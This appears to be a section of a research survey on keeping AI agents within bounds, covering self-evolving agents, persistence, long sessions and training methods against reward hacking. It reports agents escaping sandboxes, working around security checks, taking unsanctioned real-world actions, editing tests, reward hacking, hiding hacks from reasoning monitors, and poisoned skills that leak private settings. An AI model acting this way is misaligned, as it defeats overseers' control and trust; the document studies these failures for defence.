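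To test how agents handle outside tools, Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to package them for use. This is a deliberate attack, but self-evolving agents that collect their own tools are especially exposed to it. Qwen3-235B refused 7.28% of the projects, the highest rate among the six models tested. When prompted to check for safety first, it refused 69.0%. Every project was malicious, so the test did not measure how many safe ones a warned agent would reject. Shao and colleagues also recommend automatically scanning tools that agents write themselves before storing them, and checking them again at each reuse, but they did not test either measure.

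*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did test checks at both points. Its agents save procedures as reusable *skills*. In one example, an attacker asks the agent to write a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address and save it as the standard set-up. Many tasks later, someone innocently asks for the standard set-up, and the agent leaks the settings again. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried the harm into a new session.

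The SafeEvolve system has a critic model mark dangerous passages in each new skill. Another component can delete or narrow those passages but cannot add text. When a later task needs a skill, the system ranks the candidates by usefulness and risk, and it retires skills that keep leading to harm. On one agent program, OpenClaw, SafeEvolve cut harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0% but also made the agent less useful. A gentler version, which replaces a skill only if the repaired one still works on harmless tasks, kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent and cut harm by 16.0 points. All the agents ran on a single model, MiniMax-M2.7.

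In teams, a warning about a cheat is less effective once the cheat has been accepted. Vaid had an honest agent post a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. After the warning, 82% of agents cheated if the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, compared with 20% if it was unlabelled. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, so that cheats are not recorded as accepted.

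Safety checks that an agent writes for itself can misevolve too. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) finds hidden vulnerabilities in protective tools that agents developed for themselves, and recommends independent audits. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* goes further and recommends keeping the most important safety constraints where the agent can't modify them, much as an operating system protects its own memory from the programs it runs.

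## Persistence in long-running agents

*Persistence* is an agent's tendency to keep pursuing a goal after failed or blocked attempts. A constraint outside the agent's control, such as a blocked network connection, stops one action, but the agent can still try others. Suppose the booking agent needs a configuration file and gets the message "access denied". One agent would report the problem to its user and stop, while a more persistent one would keep looking for another way to get the file.

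Persistence differs from competence, which determines how likely each attempt is to work. Let $c$ be the probability that the agent tries again after a block, and $v$ the probability that a new attempt gets past the restriction. If the attempt fails, the agent is back where it started, so its overall chance $q$ of getting past is

$$q = c\,[v + (1-v)\,q], \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{cv}{1 - c(1-v)}$$

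| Chance of trying again after a block | Gets past if 1 attempt in 100 works | Gets past if 1 attempt in 1,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 50% | 9.0% |

An agent that almost never gives up gets past the restriction 9.0% of the time, even if only one attempt in 1,000 works. An agent that succeeds on one attempt in 100 but gives up after one in ten blocked attempts gets past it slightly less often. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not, since an agent may learn from each failure or run out of ideas.

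Disobedience means acting against an instruction. An agent can disobey with its first action, before meeting any obstacle, and a persistent agent can keep trying for hours within its limits. Persistence leads to disobedience only when a further attempt crosses a limit someone set.

Persistence also does not imply that an agent seeks autonomy. Anthropic uses the term *agentic misalignment* for a model that acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. A persistent agent may have no goal beyond its assigned task. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, but had observed that it would take misaligned actions to complete tasks.

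### OpenAI's model for long tasks

The best-documented case is an internal OpenAI model built to work on its own for very long periods. It disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited, monitored use by the company's staff, the model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. It sometimes looked for ways to act outside its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

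In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a method that improved the result. Its instructions were to post results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions ask participants to submit them publicly. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then publishing its result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

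OpenAI attributes the incident to persistence, because earlier models had given up on that part of the task. But those models also failed to find a weakness, so greater competence may explain some of the difference. The conflict between the instructions also mattered, because the model would have had no reason to leave the sandbox if it had followed the restriction to Slack.

In another case, the model tried to solve a problem by obtaining other systems' private solutions. When a security check blocked it, it worked around the check and openly stated that it intended to do so, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that judges single actions may miss their combined effect.

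OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long episodes. A persistent agent that forgets a restriction can cross a limit without any change in its aims, because it has no reason to see a block as intentional. Even a small rate of forgetting adds up. If an instruction has a 0.1% chance of being forgotten at each turn, the agent still remembers it after 100 turns in 90% of episodes, but after 1,000 turns in only 37%.

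OpenAI paused access and trained the model to retain instructions. The company reports that the retrained model stayed aligned through longer episodes, but gives no figures and does not describe the training tasks. It also built new evaluations from the incidents, made long sessions easier for users to inspect, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session until the user has checked it.

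OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It then restored limited internal access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody can tell from these results how much the instruction training contributed.

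### The obstacle hypothesis

Multi-turn RL may teach agents to treat limits as obstacles. This *obstacle hypothesis* is an inference from separate findings, not an experimental result. OpenAI does not say that RL caused its model's behaviour.

The hypothesis starts from evidence that multi-turn RL strengthens recovery after failure, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used small models, and the failures were ordinary mistakes in programs, games and tool calls rather than deliberate restrictions.

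The hypothesis also assumes that a deliberate block can look to the agent like any other failure, since both arrive as text in the next observation. "Access denied" may come from a badly configured server or from a decision to keep the agent out, and only the context distinguishes them. Two of the low-severity actions in OpenAI's replays show how far an agent can go after a technical fault. In one, a resource disappeared, and the model explored other machines without good reason and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. In the other, its commands hung, and it tried to stop every process it had permission to stop.

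The wording of a limit can make this confusion more likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction not to access the internet still applies if the agent finds a working connection, whereas the claim that it has no access would be false.

However, the security check incident counts against the strongest version of this assumption, because the model's reasoning correctly identified the check. A weaker version could still hold, in which an agent can tell a limit from a fault but has learned no reason to respond to them differently.

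Whether the agent learns such a reason depends on the grader. An outcome reward doesn't depend on how the agent overcame an obstacle, unless the grader also checks for crossed limits. Anthropic reports that cybersecurity evaluations select for persistence and for working around obstacles, and that agents often look for other ways to finish when a task is impossible. Training on similar tasks would change a model's weights, though evaluation alone doesn't. Flawed training tasks are also common enough to matter. When Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks.

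Finally, the habit has to carry over from training to the limits an agent meets in use. Anthropic tested a related effect by training an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other simulated systems, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models misbehaved as much. Training can evidently make a model willing to cross limits, but this training rewarded cheating, so the result doesn't show whether practice in honest recovery would do the same.

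A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, using graders with no known flaws. One copy would encounter many faults it had to repair, such as missing files and failed commands, while the other would encounter almost none. Neither would encounter a deliberate limit. Researchers would stop training when both copies solved the same share of fault-free tasks, so a difference in general competence could not explain the result.

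Both copies would then work on new tasks in a sealed simulation. In half of the tasks, an error message would come from a fault that the agent is allowed to repair. In the other half, the same message would come from a limit that the user has stated. If the hypothesis is right, the copy trained on faults will cross more of the stated limits. If that copy is more persistent only after faults, the hypothesis fails for that model. The researchers should also ask each agent to restate the limit, to rule out forgetting. If the two copies crossed limits in 6% and 3% of episodes, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 750 episodes with a limit for each copy.

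### Differences between models

Developers can reduce models' tendency to cross limits even as the models become more capable. In Anthropic's tests with deliberately weakened sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside its sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic describes the newer model as its most capable for cybersecurity engineering. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, so an inability to find weaknesses is unlikely to explain its low rate.

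The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't identify which change lowered the rate. A low rate of use doesn't mean a model stays inside its sandbox. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) found in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that recent Claude models still reached outside weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases, though they then misbehaved far less often than earlier models.

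Such behaviour has also had effects outside simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a cybersecurity exercise in which UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, obtained restricted data, and worked around limits on its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic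 Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Persistence need not be the main cause of every such incident. In three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July, a faulty set-up had left internet access open, so the models had no barrier to overcome. They had been told that their environments were simulated. In a preliminary analysis, Anthropic suggested that the models may have interpreted evidence of a real connection as consistent with a simulation. It also found recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. An agent that believes nothing real is at stake may cross a limit even if it never learned to treat limits as obstacles.

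### Sessions without a reset

Many agents now work through one task after another in a single session. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) calls these agents persistent, meaning that their conversation, notes and files carry over between tasks. The paper adapts two benchmarks for such sessions. In GAIA2, an agent handles email, calendars and contacts on a simulated phone, with up to 20 tasks in a row. In SWE-Bench Pro, it resolves up to 40 issues from one software project. The tasks and graders are unchanged, so each result can be compared with the same task done in a fresh session.

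In longer sessions, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two percentage points of their usual success rates on average, while DeepSeek v4 Pro's rate fell by 5.9 points. The share of tasks that a model solved on every repeated attempt fell in eight of nine comparisons. All three models wrote 20% to 60% less per task, and on GAIA2 the drop began with the second task, long before they ran out of context.

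Some of the saving came from sensible reuse, but agents also reused mistakes. One agent wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts, then reused it in later tasks without checking for more. Across the three models, runs whose scripts had such a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked for missing records. On the software tasks, DeepSeek v4 Pro changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times in fresh sessions.

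A larger context window worsened performance. When the agents could keep up to a million tokens of history, their success rates on SWE-Bench Pro were lower than in fresh sessions by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro. More frequent summarising of the history lost information that the agents needed.

Agents can also carry ways around a test from one task to the next. In a pilot run that the researchers excluded, a faulty set-up gave agents access to the reference solutions. The agents discovered them during early tasks and reached a 100% success rate by the third. This never happened in fresh sessions, because each reset erased the discovery. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of discovering such a flaw in any one task. With resets, it would exploit the flaw in 5% of tasks on average. If it remembered and reused the flaw throughout a 40-task session, that average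 would rise to 59%.

Froger and colleagues' remedy, *Seq-RL*, trains the agent inside long sessions. The program saves a session after about 100,000 tokens of earlier work, including failures, and the agent continues from there through six more tasks. Each task's reward $R_i$ combines its own result $r_i$ with the average result of the later tasks:

$$R_i = 0.85\,r_i + 0.15\,\operatorname{mean}(r_{i+1}, \dots, r_6)$$

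The reward for the last task depends only on that task's result. If an agent completes the first task but leaves behind a faulty script that lowers its average result on later tasks from 0.8 to 0.4, its reward for the first task falls from 0.97 to 0.91.

The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on phone tasks only. The table gives its success rates in percent.

| Training | GAIA2 search, one session | GAIA2 execution, one session | SWE-Bench Pro, fresh sessions | SWE-Bench Pro, one session |
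|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9 | 84.4 | 45.8 | 25.6 |
| Single tasks | 87.9 | 82.1 | 46.3 | 24.4 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 92.1 | 85.1 | 47.6 | 41.3 |
| Six tasks without a long history | 90.1 | 85.1 | 47.6 | 36.9 |
| Seq-RL | 92.5 | 86.3 | 48.0 | 42.0 |

Most of the improvement came from training with a long history. Adding the sequence of six tasks raised success by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, well within the margin of error, but it cut the agent's output by 21% to 41%. The trained agent also kept checking its work. On SWE-Bench Pro, it spent 2.7 turns per task on testing, compared with about 1.1 for both the untrained model and the model trained on single tasks.

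OpenAI's instruction training and Seq-RL both prepare a model for long histories, but Froger and colleagues measured task success, not whether agents respected limits. Seq-RL could also reinforce exploiting a flaw in the grader. If an agent finds the flaw in the first task and reuses it to raise its average score on later tasks from 0.4 to 1, the formula adds 0.09 to its reward for the first task.

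## Training methods for keeping agents within bounds

OpenAI's retrained model remembered limits in long episodes, but an agent that remembers a limit may still cross it if doing so earns more reward. Developers can stop rewarding the crossing, penalise it, restrict what the model learns from it, or train good conduct directly.

### Repairing tasks and graders

If the booking agent can edit the hidden test suite, the simplest fix is to make those files read-only, so that the edit fails and brings no reward. Developers can also correct instructions that contradict the grader, add missing tests, or replace absolute scores with comparisons, as Rosu and Wang did for their auditors.

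Weak tests can also reward honest mistakes. In EleutherAI's reinforcement-learning runs, many apparent hacks were honest but buggy solutions that passed because the tests covered too little. Better tests would remove the reward for these bugs, which a monitor for cheating isn't designed to flag.

The selection rule shows how much a partial repair helps. In the earlier example, a habit of exploiting graders earned an extra 0.6 reward on the 10% of tasks with a flaw, for an average advantage of 0.06. With a step size of 0.1, the habit would spread from 1% of trajectories to half in about 770 steps. Repairing nine-tenths of the flawed tasks would slow the spread to about 7,700 steps but not stop it. But if looking for flaws lowers the agent's reward by 0.02 on every sound task, the habit becomes less common once fewer than about 3.2% of tasks are flawed. The numbers are invented, but they suggest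 that graders may not need to be perfect if looking for flaws reduces reward on sound tasks.

The strictest approach is to train only on tasks that leave no room for cheating. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with Countdown-Code, an arithmetic game. The model, Qwen3-8B, receives some integers and a target, and must write a program that reaches the target using each integer once. It also returns the test that checks the program and earns the full reward if the program passes, so it can cheat by weakening the test or changing the puzzle.

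When the model trained only on separate coding problems without this loophole, it did not learn to cheat, but it barely improved at Countdown. If developers discard every doubtful task, the model may therefore gain much less of the skill they wanted to train.

### Approving steps by foresight

A sound final grader can still reward a plan that people would have rejected if they had understood it earlier. *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, addresses this by not crediting an action with later rewards. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

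Instead of an action's discounted return, MONA credits it with

$$r_t + m(h_t, a_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $m$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action is likely to be, given the history $h_t$. The overseer looks ahead, but the agent's training does not, because the overseer gives this score without knowing how the episode ends.

| Action by the booking agent | How the episode ends | Credit from the outcome | Credit under MONA |
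|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the century rule | Success | 1 | 0.8 |
| Adds the century rule | A later edit breaks the program | 0 | 0.8 |
| Edits the hidden tests | False success | 1 | 0 |

These approval scores are invented, and the outcome credits ignore discounting. The final submission in the third episode still earns a reward of 1, but that reward reinforces only the submission. MONA does the opposite of ArCHer and GiGPO, which try to carry the final reward back to the turns that produced it.

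In one MONA experiment, a language model first wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write tests that were too easy, since easy tests made the later reward more likely. MONA removed that incentive. In a simple grid game, an agent trained in the ordinary way learned to block a camera to collect extra reward, while the MONA agent did not.

With MONA, the agent can plan only as well as the overseer can predict which actions will help. If the overseer doesn't realise that opening one more file will help, the agent gets no credit for opening it, even if the repair depends on it. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single turn. A 300-turn software repair needs 300 judgements for every attempt, so developers would probably use a model as the overseer, and the agent could then learn to exploit that model's mistakes. If the overseer learns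 to score actions from records of which ones led to reward, the incentive that MONA removed can return.

### Penalising detected cheating

Developers can also leave the task as it is and subtract reward when a monitor detects misconduct. In Countdown-Code, Ward and colleagues used a monitor that detected whenever the model replaced the test with one that always passes, but no other cheat. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated in 4.7% of attempts. Trained without a penalty, it learned to replace the test in most attempts. Trained with a penalty, it stopped replacing the test, but in about 26% of attempts, up from 1.6%, it removed the rule that each integer may appear only once. The monitor missed this second cheat, so a developer relying on it would have concluded that the model was honest.

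Larger penalties gave similar results because the monitor's errors were systematic. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, a cheat earns 1, and a monitor catches a random 20% of cheats. A penalty of 4 lowers the average reward for cheating to 0.2, less than an honest attempt earns. But if the monitor never catches one particular cheat, that cheat still earns 1 whatever the penalty. Ward and colleagues chose monitors with such blind spots, so their results show the effects blind spots can have, but not how common they are.

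Discarding flagged trajectories has a similar weakness. Ward and colleagues trained a model with 135 million parameters in six toy environments. In one, the model received a reward of 1 for naming the colour of a banana and 0.1 for each word such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor detected all of these words except "indeed", and the model trained with penalties consistently added "indeed". Across the six environments, both penalising flagged trajectories and discarding them left high rates of undetected cheating.

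Filtering can fail in supervised fine-tuning too. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that a model picks up from the larger "teacher" model that wrote its training examples. Two of these traits were confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived scenario. For both, they found small sets of prompts where switching to a different teacher's responses removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not. The original teacher's other examples apparently still carried the trait. Removing visible misconduct from a self-evolving agent's training data may therefore leave the tendency in place.

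Penalties do more damage when they apply to the model's written reasoning. More generally, a model trained against a monitor may learn to mislead the monitor instead of behaving better. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

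| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Solution features associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% fall is in how often the model used certain telltale words, not in how many hacks it openly discussed. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the solution features suggest, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number mentioned openly would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number of silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46.

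In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer under this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty was responsible. The run was small and not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

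### Inoculation prompting

If developers can't stop a model from cheating during training, they can try to limit what it learns from the cheat. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction during training that permits or requests the shortcut, then remove the instruction before deployment. For the booking agent, the instruction might say that editing the tests is acceptable in this exercise. Two groups introduced the method under the same name in 2025, one including Wichers and Ebtekar and the other including Tan and Woodruff.

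The instruction makes cheating likely from the start, so training has less to change. Suppose the booking agent cheats 5% of the time without the instruction and 60% with it, and training continues until it cheats 99% of the time. Training then has to raise the log-odds of cheating by 7.5 without the instruction but only by 4.2 with it. If the whole increase remains after the instruction is removed, the agent cheats 78% of the time instead of 99%. If the instruction alone produced 99% cheating, training would change nothing, and the rate would return to 5% without the instruction. This calculation leaves out that, in practice, the model can also learn to cheat only when it has permission.

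In Countdown-Code, the best instruction Ward and colleagues tried reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with their method. The two methods performed about equally in a version where only half the prompts allowed cheating. Using such an instruction also requires developers to know roughly which shortcut to permit. And because the model still practises the cheat, it may use it again when a user's instructions resemble the permission.

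Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that, before reinforcement learning, developers give the model a relatively harmless motive for cheating. When the model cheated, training would strengthen that motive instead of a more dangerous one, such as a wish to deceive its developers.

### GRAFT

Ward and colleagues' method, *GRAFT* (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), adds two adapters to a frozen model. It confines what the agent learns from detected cheats to one adapter, which developers later remove while keeping the other.

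1. The model attempts each task with both adapters switched on, and a monitor checks the trajectory.
2. If the monitor finds no cheat, the update changes both adapters.
3. If it finds one, the update changes only the adapter to be discarded, at double strength.
4. Alongside this, the model practises tasks from a separate environment where cheating is impossible, using and updating only the adapter to be kept.
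5. After training, the developers remove the other adapter.

The monitor's verdict changes the baseline but never the reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding detection. Suppose four attempts receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the monitor flags the first as a cheat. GRPO would give the one honest success an advantage of 1 and each failure −1, so the advantages of the three unflagged attempts would sum to −1. GRAFT computes the baseline, which is the mean reward, from the unflagged attempts only. The honest success then has an advantage of 1.33 and each failure −0.67, so the three advantages sum to zero.

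| Training on Countdown-Code | Attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Reward penalty | About 26% |
| GRAFT without separating the updates | About 22% |
| GRAFT, before removing the adapter | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after removing the adapter | Nearly 0% |

With the adapter removed, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the original model in a version of the game where cheating was impossible. Separating the updates is essential, since removing an adapter that had learned from everything left much of the cheating in place (third row).

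The method also suppressed cheats the monitor could not detect. In Countdown-Code, this was partly because the model was already earning reward from the detectable cheat and had little to gain from finding others. An undetected cheat may also cause a smaller update if the discarded adapter, like an inoculation prompt, already makes cheating likely. Or the update may mainly strengthen features the discarded adapter has already learned. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for these last two explanations limited.

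GRAFT removes undetected cheats only if what the adapter learns from detected ones extends to them. It can also reduce performance. Successful honest attempts update both adapters, so discarding one may remove some useful skill. If the model starts to cheat in every attempt, it produces no honest successes to learn from. Practice with the kept adapter alone made no significant difference in Countdown-Code, but without this practice, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two of the six toy environments. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* as limited to small models and simple monitors. In the reinforcement-learning tests, the monitors were fixed rules, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters.

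Other methods restrict training updates without flagging individual cheats. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, steer training towards regions where the reward is more accurate. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* reports that updates change direction much more in runs that lead to hacking than in clean runs, and restricts the updates to a set of directions taken from clean training. The second method needs some training that developers can trust to be clean.

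### Training beneficial traits

Blocking known misconduct doesn't prepare an agent for situations nobody foresaw. OpenAI has tried to train general good conduct instead. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, wrote synthetic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. Each conversation includes something that makes the good response harder, such as uncertainty or a competing incentive. For example, 凤凰网's *OpenAI新论文* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes a user who can't find a clinical study the model cited earlier. A good response admits that the model can't verify the study and withdraws the claim.

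These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and ordinary reinforcement-learning tasks made up the rest. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a model trained with the same computing power on ordinary tasks alone. The benchmarks included tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful agentic behaviour. When the researchers limited the conversations to health topics, the model still improved on tests unrelated to health.

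Prompts that assigned the trained model a harmful persona were also less effective at making it behave badly, while prompts for helpful behaviour worked as well as before. The model also resisted harmful fine-tuning better, especially outside health, but the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore can't yet say whether the improvement came from the trait data or from reinforcement learning in general.

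OpenAI's environments and training data are not public. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (December 2026), Samyani and Jozdien tried to reproduce the main results with open models and their own synthetic data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps of GRPO, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step, or 51,200 attempts in all. The model improved on the traits in unfamiliar domains and on general alignment benchmarks, and it resisted harmful personas better. The results were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small.

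Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data was not good enough to teach these models more, and that newer models have less room to improve. A developer could tell these explanations apart by training the same models on better conversations and testing them on harder benchmarks. The replication shows that the effect does not depend on OpenAI's private data, but it does not yet show that the method works reliably across models.

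### Teaching reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides Anthropic's best evidence for broad alignment training. The researchers tested models in fictional dilemmas where an AI agent with tools could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Most of the safety data for Claude 4 had been ordinary chat without tools, and they think this largely explains why those models misbehaved.

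They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three dilemmas.

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
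| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the second row, every example showed an AI declining to misbehave, yet the rate fell by only a third. In the next row's examples, the AI also explained why it declined. The advice examples had the least in common with the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the model had no tools, but they worked as well as 28 times as much data on dilemmas like those in the test. Their quality mattered a lot, because the rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles.

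Training a model on dilemmas similar to those in a test can make the test misleading. Such training brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas.

The study also found that these gains last through reinforcement learning, but it tested this in environments designed to teach harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. The booking agent might learn from the advice data why it shouldn't edit the tests, yet still learn over thousands of episodes that editing them increases its reward.

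In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which one method generalised poorly and others generalised well. But the May results come from older models and a limited set of tests, whereas Lindsey was describing broader experience with later models. The May study is good evidence that teaching reasons can carry over to new situations, but developers can't assume it will.

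The reasons for a rule also help only if the model applies them honestly. An agent that can explain why a rule exists may also be able to argue that it doesn't apply to the current case. Anthropic lists motivated reasoning among the alignment problems behind its 2026 security incidents.

Some gains from targeted training extend to longer interactions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten failures that benchmarks already measured, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods reduced these failures, and the improvement held in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Reducing failures that are already measured is less demanding than preventing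 misconduct that nobody has yet described.

### Which methods have been tested on agents

The strongest results for several methods come from experiments on single answers. The table lists the kind of training in each experiment separately from the behaviour tested.

| Method | Training | Tested behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with no room for cheating | Reinforcement learning on single answers | Single answers |
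| MONA | Reinforcement learning over a few steps | Short tasks and a grid game |
| Penalties for detected cheats | Reinforcement learning on single answers | Single answers |
| Inoculation prompting and GRAFT | Reinforcement learning on single answers; imitation of coding agents | Single answers; coding tasks of up to 64 turns |
| Beneficial traits | Reinforcement learning, partly on conversations | Mostly conversations, with some agentic benchmarks |
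| Teaching reasons | Imitation, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Fictional dilemmas with tools |

GRAFT's agent test trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded trajectories from frontier models. Half of the trajectories contained cheating, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of those. The labelled trajectories updated only an adapter, which was then discarded. After training, the researchers gave the model 99 new tasks with exploitable graders and told it to cheat. It never did, while Qwen3-32B without this training cheated in about 30% of tasks and a version trained without separating the updates cheated in about 80%. With only 99 tasks, the trained model's true cheating rate could still be as high as 3%.

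When the agent was not told to cheat, its cheating rate stayed below about 5% under most methods, including inoculation prompting, so this test could not clearly separate the methods. Ward and colleagues trained only one model per method. The agent also learned from a fixed set of trajectories, so it could not discover new cheats by trial and error.

Longer episodes may also make GRAFT less efficient. Its monitor flags whole trajectories, so one cheat near the end sends everything the agent learned in the earlier turns to the adapter that developers will remove. If each turn has an independent 1% chance of containing a cheat, 47% of 64-turn episodes will contain at least one, compared with 1% of single-turn episodes. Flagging individual turns would preserve more of the honest work, but the monitor would have to identify which turns belonged to the cheat.

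Teaching reasons and training beneficial traits have better evidence that the trained conduct carries over to agents' decisions, while GRAFT has better evidence of reducing cheating. No experiment in the table trained agents by reinforcement learning on long episodes and then measured whether they respected limits. OpenAI's instruction-retention training came closest, but the company published no figures for it.
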